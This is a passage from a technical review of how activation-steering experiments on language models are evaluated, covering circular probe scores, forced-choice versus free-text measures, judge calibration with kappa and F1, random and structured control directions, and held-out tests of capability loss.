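A score is circular if the tool that produced the steering direction also decides whether steering worked. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, train a linear probe to recognize a concept, then steer along its weight vector w. The probe gives an activation h the logit

g = wᵀh + b

and converts it to a probability. Adding a push of length α along w raises the logit to g + α‖w‖. Their target is a probability of 0.9999, which corresponds to a logit of 9.21, so they set

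α = (9.21 − g)/‖w‖

For example, if g = 1.2 and ‖w‖ = 0.8, α is about 10. They then count steering as successful if the same probe's output is at least 0.9999. To steer away from a concept, they use a target of 0.0001 in the same way.

The success rate was 1.000 in all eight combinations of dataset and steering direction. The formula guarantees this result, whatever the model writes. A random direction u of length 1 would also succeed with α = (9.21 − g)/wᵀu, provided that wᵀu is positive. If wᵀu is 0.02, the push has to be about 400 instead of 10. The length of the push is therefore more informative than the success rate. Its median ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across the eight combinations, but the largest push was 249. In 17% to 46% of cases, the activation already met the target, so it received no push but still counted as a success.

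The probe's result can differ greatly from the content of the text. In the one sample output steered toward hate speech, the model wrote a sentence praising diverse perspectives and an inclusive society.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that success on the probe doesn't guarantee good text, and they also had the outputs rated by a language model that was not told which method had produced each one. They steered the sentiment of answers to 100 neutral movie-review prompts, with three random seeds each, and compared RAPTOR with GCS, an earlier method that represents a concept as a distribution of directions. The judge's average rating of sentiment strength, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with RAPTOR.

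RAPTOR's vectors therefore affect the text, but a perfect probe score corresponds to a gain of only 1.14 points with the judge. These averages also cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every condition gave a valid output. The quality ratings, 7.91 for RAPTOR and 7.88 for GCS, come from the same cases, so they are weak evidence of how often steering breaks the text. The test covers only sentiment, so the results for hate speech, sarcasm and factual statements have no independent check.

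An automatic judge can introduce a weaker form of circularity. Castillo and colleagues say they used the same language model to write the example texts for the vectors and to judge the answers. If that model interprets a concept unusually, both the vector and the score will reflect that interpretation. A judge from another developer, or a sample of human ratings, would help detect this.

### Does a forced-choice score measure meaning?

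When a steered model picks answer C more often, steering may have shifted it towards C's content or just towards the letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by relabelling the answers. It uses NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

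One experiment used CAA directions built from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. It then kept the directions and coefficient fixed and changed only the answer format. One version swapped the meanings of A and C, another had the model answer with the label words themselves, and a third had it answer with invented code words defined in the prompt.

For each item in each format, the effect of random directions of the same length was subtracted from the gain toward the intended label. The format's score was the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation across items, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of labels.

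| Answer format | Standardized effect |
|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 |
| A and C swapped | 0.00 |
| Label words | 5.49 |
| Code words | 4.71 |

This index compares steering with random disturbances within one format, so 5.49 does not mean that steering works better with words than with letters. Gao and colleagues caution that the index is not a Cohen effect size for a population.

Steering still affected the model in the swapped version, despite the zero. Before standardization, it produced a shift of 3.19 toward the letters that had been correct originally, but only 0.02 toward the intended labels. The vector contains more than a preference for letters, since it moved the model toward the intended label when the answers were words or code words. With swapped letters, the preferences for the old letter and the intended meaning seem to offset each other. The zero is also an average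 over 12 combinations of model and label pair, and the effect was positive in six to eight of them, depending on the random directions used for comparison.

A forced-choice gain in the original format can therefore come from the answer's letter, its meaning or both. Gao and colleagues also varied the row order and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In these tests, three models mostly followed the original answer symbol, while Qwen2.5-7B mostly followed the meaning. On Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of social judgements, meaning had the stronger influence on average.

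The NormBank vectors were especially prone to this problem because each letter always had the same meaning in the training questions. The published CAA vectors of Panickssery and colleagues were less affected. Swapping A and B left these vectors' effects on hallucination and refusal at 0.94 to 1.10 times the original size. A likely reason is that the letters are balanced in their data.

Balancing the letters also helped on NormBank, where Gao and colleagues averaged the directions from all six ways of assigning the three labels to the letters. On average across the four models, the advantage of the symbol over the meaning fell from +0.58 to −0.96, although it stayed slightly positive for Mistral-7B. The gain in the original format fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so much of the original score had depended on the fixed letters. Experimenters should therefore balance the letters when they build the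 vector and swap them again when they test it.

### When forced choice and free text disagree

A forced-choice score isn't a reliable guide to free text, even when the answer letters are balanced. Gao and colleagues applied the published CAA vectors to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. Their forced-choice score was the change in the log-probability of the target answer relative to its alternative. For free text, they used the median of three judge models' ratings of the behaviour, each from 0 to 10.

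| Behaviour | Forced-choice change | Free-text change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.32 | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | +3.28 | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

The vectors for hallucination and refusal looked equally strong in forced choice, but only the hallucination vector changed what the models wrote. The sycophancy vector looked weak in forced choice but did change the free text, so screening vectors by forced choice would have discarded it. The two tests used different coefficients and questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. One judge recorded an average change in refusal of exactly zero, so the free-text questions may have been unlikely to prompt refusals with or without steering.

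The effect on free text also differed between models, which the average doesn't show. The hallucination vector raised the free-text rating by 2.72 in the 13B model but by only 0.29 in the 7B model, where the interval includes zero. The forced-choice gains were much closer, at 3.81 and 2.82. Forced choice is a reasonable way to study how steering changes a preference between given answers, but a claim about what a steered model writes needs evidence from text it generates.

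### Checking an automatic judge

Raw agreement with human raters can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of answers are failures, a judge that rejects every answer agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if the judge and the human assigned labels independently, each using labels at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that rejects everything has p_o = p_e = 0.9, so its kappa is 0.

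Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-nano as the judge for ASTEER. They checked it against human labels for 600 randomly chosen answers, 100 for each combination of model and method, and found a kappa of 0.83. The judge's agreement with GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was lower, at 0.74. Both are good results for an automatic judge.

Even a high kappa allows a sizeable error in the success rate when success is rare. Suppose that 10% of answers truly succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of these but also 5% of the failures. It reports a success rate of 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%, about a third too high, yet its kappa is 0.74. If human labels provide the two acceptance rates, the experimenter can correct the result:

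true rate = (reported rate − false acceptance rate)/(true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. The acceptance rates may change with the coefficient, because incoherent text is harder to judge. The human sample should therefore include outputs from weak, intermediate and strong steering.

Castillo and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with those of three people, who rated 150 samples on the AXBENCH scales. The judge gave the same rating as the human in 60% of cases for the concept, 53% for the instruction and 42% for fluency. Kappa, calculated from their published counts, is about 0.40, 0.14 and 0.14. The human raters matched each other exactly in 54%, 35% and 59% of cases on the same three scales.

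Most of the disagreement on fluency arises because the judge is stricter than people are. Of the 88 samples that people rated 2, the judge rated 73 as 1. The judge's ranking of samples is more reliable than its exact scores, since the average human rating was 0.44 for samples the judge rated 0, 1.50 for those it rated 1, and 2.00 for those it rated 2. A large drop in the judge's fluency score is therefore good evidence that the text got worse.

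The instruction ratings are a bigger problem for a harmonic mean. People rated 22 samples 0 for following the instruction, and the judge gave only one of them a 0. Under the AXBENCH formula, one missed zero can raise an answer's score from 0 to at least 1. Human ratings on this scale are inconsistent, so some of the 22 zeros may be too harsh, but the judge probably fails to give a 0 to many answers that ignore the instruction.

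Luo and colleagues evaluated their judge with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels. For each label, let TP be the answers to which the judge correctly gives that label, FP those to which it gives the label wrongly, and FN those with the label that it misses. Then

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

With 90 failures and 10 successes, a judge that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.95 for failures and 0 for successes, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. The STEERCHECK judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.562 and failed its calibration test. Luo and colleagues therefore based their conclusions about free text on three human raters and treated the judge's comparisons with control directions as descriptive only.

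Steering studies report differences between conditions, so agreement on single answers is only an indirect check. In the test of the published CAA vectors, Gao and colleagues compared the judges with blinded human ratings of 180 answers. The weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.929 between the judges and the final human scores, and 0.920 between the two main human raters. The judges and humans agreed on the sign of the steering effect in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, behaviour and coefficient compared. Even a well-calibrated judge can therefore get the direction of an effect wrong in a small sample.

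### What to measure at a coefficient of zero

The unsteered model's output should be scored for concept, relevance and fluency, just as the steered output is. On Pythia, difference-in-means steering at a strength of 0.2 raises the concept score by only 0.22 over the unsteered model and lowers quality by 0.43.

Even scores that sound absolute need an unsteered baseline. The blinded judge in the RAPTOR study also rated "overall steering success" from 1 to 10. Gao and colleagues report an average of 6.05 for their method, but the unsteered outputs scored 5.61, so steering added only 0.44 points.

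For forced choice, the baseline should show that the unsteered model understands every answer format, because a model that misunderstood the answer key could look as if it resisted steering. On NormBank, average accuracy across the six letter assignments was between 47% and 51% for the four models, compared with 33% for guessing. The two Llama 2 models decoded pairs of code words correctly only 71% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so Gao and colleagues left the code-word results for those models out of their behavioural evidence.

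Scoring the unsteered model more than once gives an estimate of the noise. Castillo and colleagues report separate zero-strength results for difference-in-means and probe steering, although neither method changes the model at that strength. The two concept scores on Pythia are 0.28 and 0.26, so a difference of 0.02 between methods should not count as evidence that one is better.

A coefficient of zero may not turn steering off, so this is also worth checking. In the model that Castillo and colleagues trained, three of the four steering methods have concept scores of 0.27 or 0.28 at zero strength. The fourth, which blocks some of the model's own control signals, scores 0.40, probably because the blocking continues when the strength is zero. Its gain at full strength is 0.55 measured from its own zero point, but 0.68 measured from the unblocked model's 0.27.

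## Negative controls: directions that should not work

A steered model can score higher than its unsteered baseline for reasons unrelated to the concept. The vector may simply disturb the model, it may point into a part of activation space where any change has large effects, or the example texts may have differed in something besides the concept. Each explanation implies that certain other directions would also raise the concept's score. An experimenter can test it by steering along one of those directions and checking whether the score rises.

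| Control direction | How to build it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution, then rescale the vector | Any push of this size raises the score |
| Main activation subspace | Find the few directions along which activations vary most and mix them with random weights | Any push along heavily used directions raises the score |
| Orthogonal | Take a random direction and subtract its component along the concept direction | The score rises without movement along the concept direction |
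| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels at random among all the example texts, then use difference-in-means | These texts and this method give an effective vector whatever the labels |
| Sign-randomized | Keep the example pairs, but flip each one with probability one half before averaging | The same, with each comparison kept inside its pair |
| Another concept | Build a direction for a different concept in the same way | Any meaningful direction raises the score |
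| Exact negation | Multiply the concept direction by −1 | The effect doesn't depend on the sign |

The exact negation of a concept's direction should produce the opposite effect, while most other controls should produce none. Another concept's direction can serve as either kind of control. In the audit of 17 models, Wu, Zhao and Chen used Tokyo's direction as a control for Paris and required it to shift the score the opposite way.

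### The same search for every direction

A control is informative only if it had the same chance to succeed as the concept direction. Giving the two vectors equal length doesn't guarantee this, because later layers may barely respond to a random direction. An experimenter can instead match any control by off-target KL, choosing its coefficient so that it changes unrelated predictions as much as the concept direction does.

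Raj ran both versions at 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and coefficient, with 20 random directions for each. CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions in 105 of the 109 cases at equal length and in 92 at equal KL. One would expect this drop if many of the random directions had been applied too weakly at equal length. The count fell most in Mistral-7B, from 30 of 30 to 24, although only 82% of the KL searches in that model found a coefficient within the 10% tolerance.

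Reporting the best score from a coefficient grid also biases that score upward. If only the concept direction gets a grid search, it will tend to beat a control tested at a single coefficient, even when neither direction has any effect.

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by using only neutral prompts to choose the coefficients for both real and control directions. Raj tests the controls on new data at the layer and coefficient already chosen for CAA, adjusting only the coefficient's size in the KL-matched version. This removes the selection bias, but the layer is still one that suited CAA. The result therefore shows that a typical random direction does worse than CAA at that layer, but not how well a random direction would do if its layer were chosen by a search over all layers.

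Labels fix the sign of a concept direction in advance, but a random direction has no natural sign. If the experimenter tries both signs of the concept direction and keeps the better one, they should do the same for each control.

### Why isotropic directions are easy to beat

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Let u be the concept direction and r an isotropic direction, both of length 1, in a space with d dimensions. The distribution of r stays the same however the coordinate axes turn, so u can serve as the first axis. The cosine rᵀu is then the first coordinate, r₁. The squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same expected value, so

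E[r₁²] = 1/d

Because the average of r₁ is zero, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d, or 0.0140 for Qwen3-14B (d = 5120). Luo and colleagues measured 0.0141 in 320 draws. A cosine of 0.30 is more than 21 standard deviations from the average, so no practical number of draws would include one.

The same holds for the gradient of the behaviour score, ∇s, which determines the effect of a small push. An isotropic direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with ∇s, while Luo and colleagues measured 0.154 for their CAA vector, 11 times as much. A direction can reach 0.154 for many reasons, including a shared writing style or a preference for one answer letter. If a direction outperforms isotropic ones, general disturbance can't be the whole explanation, but these other reasons remain possible.

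The NormBank vectors of Gao and colleagues, for example, clearly outperformed random directions of equal length, but much of their effect followed the answer letters used in training rather than the intended meaning.

Random directions within the main activation subspace are a harder test. Suppose the subspace has k dimensions and the part of u inside it has length ℓ. By the same argument as before, the cosine has a standard deviation of ℓ/√k, which can't exceed 0.354 for k = 8. Luo and colleagues used the top eight directions and measured 0.338. This implies ℓ ≈ 0.955, so about 91% of the CAA vector's squared length lies in 8 of the model's 5,120 dimensions. Steering along a random direction in this subspace therefore often steers toward or away from the CAA vector too.

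### What 960 control directions did in Qwen3-14B

Luo and colleagues built a CAA direction against sycophancy at layer 28 and tested it on 128 forced-choice questions. The score is the logit of the desired answer minus that of the sycophantic one. They drew 320 directions from each of three control families and set every direction's coefficient to produce an off-target KL of about 0.1. The CAA direction raised the score by 4.23.

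| Control family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat CAA | Standard deviation of cosine with CAA | Draws with cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

By the test Luo and colleagues fixed in advance, CAA's average effect beat the first two families but not the sign-randomized one. The four sign-randomized draws that beat CAA have cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they are close to CAA's direction. The isotropic directions also raised the score by an average of 1.12, which is 26.5% of CAA's effect.

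The researchers then pooled the three families and grouped the directions by their cosine with CAA. The groups they list cover 846 of the 960 directions.

| Average cosine with CAA | Directions | Average effect | Share of CAA's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | +1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | +1.23 | 29% |
| +0.12 | 53 | +2.31 | 54% |
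| +0.30 | 82 | +3.07 | 73% |
| +0.49 | 63 | +3.60 | 85% |
| +0.69 | 55 | +3.84 | 91% |
| +0.90 | 26 | +4.13 | 97% |
| +1.00 (CAA) | 1 | +4.23 | 100% |

Directions with a cosine of 0.30 to the CAA direction achieved 73% of its effect, and those with cosines of 0.49 or higher were within 15% of it. Luo and colleagues conclude that CAA outperforms nearly orthogonal directions, but that the data don't show that it is the unique direction for this behaviour. They call the profile descriptive because they observed the cosines instead of assigning them, and because the families differ in more than their cosines. The profile also covers only one behaviour, layer and model.

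### Separating the effect of the sign

The 73% figure understates how special the CAA direction is, because part of the effect occurs whichever way the vector points. We can separate out that part by splitting the effect into directional and sign-independent parts, as we did earlier for Raj's free-text scores. For the groups that have a counterpart with nearly the opposite cosine, the split gives the following results.

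| Cosine with CAA | Effect, positive side | Effect, negative side | Directional part | Sign-independent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | +2.31 | +1.09 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| 0.49 | +3.60 | −0.70 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| 0.89 | +4.13 | −3.40 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | +4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | 0.17 |

The last row compares CAA with its exact negation. The directional part grows roughly in proportion to the cosine, as the first-order formula for small pushes predicts. At a cosine of 0.30, proportional growth would give a directional part of 1.2 to 1.4, about a third of CAA's. Most of the 3.07 in that group would then be a shift that doesn't depend on the sign. This split is approximate because the first three rows compare different directions, not exact opposites. Running the exact negation of all 960 directions would measure it directly.

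The isotropic average of 1.12 must also come from effects that don't depend on a direction's sign. Every isotropic direction is as likely to be drawn as its negation, so effects that reverse with the sign cancel in a large sample. Chance doesn't explain the average either, because the effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.75 between draws, which gives an average over 320 draws a standard error of about 0.04. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues constructed directions with a chosen cosine to the behaviour's gradient and found average effects of 2.00 at a cosine of 0.03 and 1.70 at 0.02. A straight line through these two points gives 1.10 at a cosine of zero, close to the isotropic average.

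This may be because the unsteered model prefers the sycophantic answer on most of these questions, in which case any disturbance that weakens its preferences would raise the score. If so, random directions should raise the score on questions where the model starts out sycophantic and lower it on the others. Researchers could check this without any new steering.

The sign-independent part of CAA's own effect is only 0.17, so it would be a mistake to subtract the isotropic average from that effect and treat 26.5% of it as unspecific. Random steering vectors probably have to be longer than CAA's to reach the same KL, and longer vectors may well cause more sign-independent change.

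### Why flipping the pairs leaves so much of the concept

Sign-randomized directions should contain no information about the concept, since the flips are random. Yet a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with CAA, and about one in twenty had a cosine above 0.9. Luo and colleagues derive the reason. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, u the CAA direction at length 1, and εᵢ a random sign, +1 or −1. The control direction is

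v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

Its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢᵀu. The signs are independent and average zero, so this component has a variance of (1/n²) Σ (dᵢᵀu)². The squared length of v has an expected value of (1/n²) Σ ‖dᵢ‖², because the products of different signs also average zero. The cosine is the component divided by the length. If the length stays close to its typical value, the standard deviation of the cosine is about

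A = √[Σ (dᵢᵀu)² / Σ ‖dᵢ‖²]

A² is the share of the pair differences' total squared length that lies along the concept direction. The number of pairs cancels out of this ratio, so collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't change it.

For example, suppose each pair difference has a component of 3 along the concept and a component of 4 in a direction specific to that pair. Its length is 5, so A = 3/5 = 0.6. With 100 pairs, the true average keeps the full 3 along the concept, while the pair-specific components mostly cancel, leaving 4/√100 = 0.4. After random flips, the concept component typically shrinks to 3/√100 = 0.3 and the other component is still 0.4. The length is then 0.5, and the typical cosine is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With 10,000 pairs, the components are 0.03 and 0.04, and the cosine is still 0.6.

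The randomized vector is shorter than the real one (0.5 versus 3.03), but scaling it up to match the real vector's length or KL also scales up the part of the concept that remains in it. Leaving it at its own length would not help, since the control could then fail to steer the model only because it is small.

For the Qwen3-14B direction, A is 0.606 and the measured standard deviation of the cosine is 0.577. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation for 21 combinations of layer and example set, using two behaviours and two Qwen models. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.979 and an average error of 0.075. An experimenter can compute and report both A and the standard deviation from stored activations, without running the model again.

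Braun found that CAA works more reliably when the individual pair differences point in nearly the same direction as their average, as measured by their mean cosine with it. If all pair differences are equally long, A is the root-mean-square of these cosines, so it is at least as large as the absolute value of their mean. Sign-randomized directions therefore overlap most with the real one for the behaviours with the most consistent examples. If all pair differences are identical, every sign-randomized direction is the concept direction or its negation, except in rare draws where the flips cancel completely. About half of the draws would then match the real direction's effect, however specific that effect was.

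The overlap comes partly from an uneven number of flips. If exactly half of the pairs are reversed, anything that all pairs share cancels. In the example with components of 3 and 4, no concept component would remain. In general, the numerator of A would then depend on how much the values dᵢᵀu vary between pairs, not on their average. Luo and colleagues balanced the signs this way in a later experiment, within blocks of 16 pairs, but did not publish the cosines for that design. Subtracting the component along u from each draw is a cruder way to get the same result.

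No flipping scheme can separate the concept from a feature that always accompanies it. In Luo and colleagues' examples, the desired answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Each flip reverses both the concept and the opening word, so when a randomized direction has a high cosine similarity to the CAA direction, either could cause its effect. Separating the two would require examples with balanced opening words.

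Shuffling the labels among all texts gives a similar formula, with each text's difference from the overall average in place of dᵢ. Texts from different pairs usually also differ in topic, which increases the denominator and reduces the overlap. The shuffled direction may then mostly reflect topic, which makes it easier to beat.

### Controls whose average is zero

Raj's experiments seem to contradict the isotropic result in Qwen3-14B. CAA raised the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the average change for all three types of control was close to zero.

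| Control | Average gain | Cases in which CAA exceeds the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Sign-randomized, equal length | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Isotropic, equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions. The averages are weak evidence for this, because the design would bring them close to zero even if individual control directions had large effects. In all three families, a direction is as likely as its opposite, so effects that reverse with the direction cancel. The gain also counts an increase in probability as positive when steering toward the behaviour and negative when steering away from it. A random disturbance that always raised the probability by 0.05 would therefore count as +0.05 in the first case and −0.05 in the second, and would average to about zero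 if the two cases were similarly common.

Such disturbances occur in these models. In Raj's free-text test, steering in either direction raised the hallucination score. It may also matter that Luo and colleagues measured logits for one behaviour in one model, while Raj measured probabilities, which can barely change near 0 or 1, and averaged over seven behaviours and four models. But determining whether random directions had a sign-independent effect in Raj's data would require separate averages for positive and negative steering.

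The comparison with single draws is better evidence, and it is less favourable to CAA. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the sign-randomized directions in only 17 of 32 cases, even though those directions had an average gain of 0.003. A likely reason is that some of them overlap with the concept direction. If their cosines with it were distributed as in Qwen3-14B, where 4.7% exceeded 0.9, 62% of sets of 20 draws would include at least one direction with a cosine above 0.9. Raj doesn't report the cosines, and they may well be smaller, because balanced answer letters add a large difference to the pairs, and its sign varies from pair to pair.

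In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that control directions had small effects. They trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and steered six models along its weights while they answered 617 other questions. At the largest coefficients, −5 and +5, the added vector was a quarter as long as a typical activation. The table gives the reduction in error rate between those two coefficients, in percentage points.

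| Model | Learned direction | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

Taking the difference between opposite coefficients removes any effect that is the same for both signs, so these numbers measure only the effect that depends on sign, which should be small for a random direction. The result is still compatible with a general disturbance that raises or lowers the error rate at both coefficients, though in Qwen2-7B the controls stayed near the unsteered error rate.

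The two controls are also almost the same vector. The orthogonal one is the random direction minus its component along the learned direction. In Qwen2-7B, with 3,584 dimensions, that component is typically 1.7% of the random direction's length, so the two vectors have a cosine of about 0.9999. The gaps between their results, up to 1.4 points, thus roughly measure how much the error rate changes for reasons unrelated to the learned direction.

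Cho and colleagues define specificity as the effect of the learned direction minus that of the orthogonal one, and it is at least 4.1 points in every model. Specificity defined this way rises when the control moves the error rate the wrong way. Gemma-2-2B scores 7.3, more than Llama-3.1-8B, although its orthogonal control moved the error rate further than the learned direction did. A random direction has no natural sign, so comparing the sizes of the effects is fairer, and by that comparison the learned direction in Gemma fails.

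The Gemma results may be mostly noise. With 617 questions, the difference between two error rates near 57% has a standard error of about 2.8 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The effects of 9.1 to 10.0 points in the other models are more than three times their standard errors, so the evidence for a specific direction is good in three of the six models. Cho and colleagues appear to have used one random direction per model. Testing twenty or more random directions would show how far they usually move the error rate.

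### Orthogonal directions from inside the vector

A random direction is already nearly orthogonal to the concept direction, so removing the remaining overlap adds little. It is more informative to split the concept direction into orthogonal parts and steer with each.

Gao and colleagues did this with their NormBank vectors by finding the directions to which the model's choice between answer letters is most sensitive, then splitting each vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The part along those directions had only 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the shift toward the original letters. Its cosine with the full vector is √0.154 ≈ 0.39. A direction can therefore differ a lot from the concept vector and still have nearly the same effect on the score, which is consistent with the high values at moderate cosines in Qwen3-14B.

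A small component of a steering vector can also work against the rest. Azizi and colleagues looked for sharp directions, along which a slight change to the steering vector changes the model's behaviour most. These directions account for 1–5% of the squared length of a CAA vector, and removing them leaves a vector with a cosine above 0.974 to the original. Steering along the sharp directions alone pushed 53–100% of inputs away from the target. As noted earlier, that rate doesn't account for the unsteered score, but the result is still a reason not to treat cosine as a measure of how harmless a control is.

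*Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, and tests it on refusal. When one random direction replaced one of the two that define the plane, most models became harder to control, but Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to control. This plane still contains the refusal direction, so continued control is not evidence against specificity. A
 proper negative control uses a plane spanned by two random directions. In that test, Qwen2.5-3B was a partial exception to the expected lack of effect, because its behaviour changed erratically as the angle changed.

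Orthogonal controls are most convincing when success requires a precise result. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model to keep track of a state that changes with every move in a sequence. They changed the stored state by editing 16 dimensions of the residual stream, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Editing 16 random dimensions, or dimensions orthogonal to the identified ones, succeeded in only about 2% of cases. A general disturbance is unlikely to produce the correct next state, so this comparison rules out far more alternative explanations than a rise in a behaviour score would.

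### Directions for other concepts

A direction built for a different concept has the structure that random directions lack. Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen model toward converting verbs to the past tense and a Llama model toward translating English into Spanish. Both vectors worked, producing 54% of the effect of copying the correct activations into all remaining layers in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Llama responded selectively to the translation vector, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same length, a lack of specificity that only the structured controls could reveal. Because the models had different tasks, the difference in selectivity may come from the tasks rather than the models.

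Raj measured how far each of seven behaviour directions moves the scores for the other six, at seven depths in four models, with every push set to 20% of the residual length. The average absolute change was 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. In three of the four models, CAA worked best at a similar depth, between 35% and 52%. Unrelated directions may therefore also have strong effects at a layer chosen for its strong effect, so controls should run at that layer and not at an average one.

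The cosine between two behaviour directions only weakly predicted the sign and size of the transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The correlation fell to 0.04 when signs were ignored. A control concept is therefore not guaranteed to be harmless just because its direction is orthogonal to the target.

The meaning of the control concept also matters. A direction for accepting shutdown should affect wanting to continue operating, and vice versa, so an effect between related concepts like these is not evidence of poor specificity. Safer controls are several unrelated concepts, or an opposed pair for which the experimenter has predicted the sign of the effect beforehand.

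## Tests on new data and on abilities that should not change

If a concept direction beats random directions, it has an effect of its own at one layer and coefficient, on one kind of question. The effect may still vanish on other questions, and the model may lose abilities that nobody measured. To check, an experimenter keeps the layer and coefficient fixed and tests them on data not used to choose them.

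### Build, choose, confirm

Testing on new data takes three separate sets of examples. The experimenter builds the direction from the first, chooses the layer and coefficient on the second, and tests the result, unchanged, on the third. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 question pairs to build the direction, 300 to choose the setting and 300 to confirm it. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the numbers were only 204, 68 and 68.

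If a setting fails on the confirmation set, the experimenter has to accept the result and use new questions for any further attempt. Suppose a useless setting has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the experimenter tries up to ten such settings on the same questions, replacing each one that fails, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40% if the results are independent. From the first retry on, the experimenter is using the confirmation questions to select a setting, which favours lucky scores just as the original selection did.

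### How much steering fits within a limit on lost accuracy

Raj applied this procedure to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, steering each behaviour up and down, for 56 combinations in total. Raj chose the layer using only the behaviour score, but chose the coefficient to also preserve scores on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation).

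For each test k, let L_k(c) be the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy at coefficient c. A coefficient is allowed if

min L_k(c) ≥ −ε

where the minimum runs over the three tests and ε is the limit. Choosing the allowed coefficient with the largest behavioural gain at limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points traces what Raj calls a behaviour-capability frontier.

The frozen settings were then tested on new questions. A setting passed if the interval for its behavioural gain lay above zero and it again met the limit on all three ability tests.

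| Limit on lost accuracy | Nonzero settings | Settings that survived | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavioural gains carried over well to new questions. Across the 109 different nonzero settings, the rank correlation between gains on the selection questions and on the new ones was 0.945. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour. The ability results were much less stable. All 24 settings had met the limit on the selection questions, but 15 missed it on the new ones.

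Much of that failure may be due to the size of the tests, because the limit applies to the lower end of an interval, not to the measured loss. Suppose that steering does no net harm but changes 4% of answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With n questions, the standard error of the accuracy change is about √(0.04/n). MMLU and HellaSwag each had 1,500 new questions, which gives a standard error of 0.52 points and an interval that reaches 1.0 point below the measured change. Such a setting would meet the 1-point limit about half the time on each of these two tests, and about 40% of the time on ARC-Challenge, which had 1,172 questions. If the three results are independent, it would pass all three tests about 10% of the time. With a 3-point limit, it would almost always pass.

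Raj acknowledges that conservative intervals may explain part of the low survival at 1 point, so the 37.5% is a poor estimate of how often steering does damage. The 3-point result is more informative. At 3 points, 11 of 55 settings failed the ability tests and seven failed the behaviour test, with three failing both.

### Abilities outside the limit

A limit on three tests protects other abilities only if those abilities decline along with the test scores. Raj checked two more measures at the 3-point settings. Accuracy on 64 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by an average of 6.6%, which means the steered models predicted the text less well.

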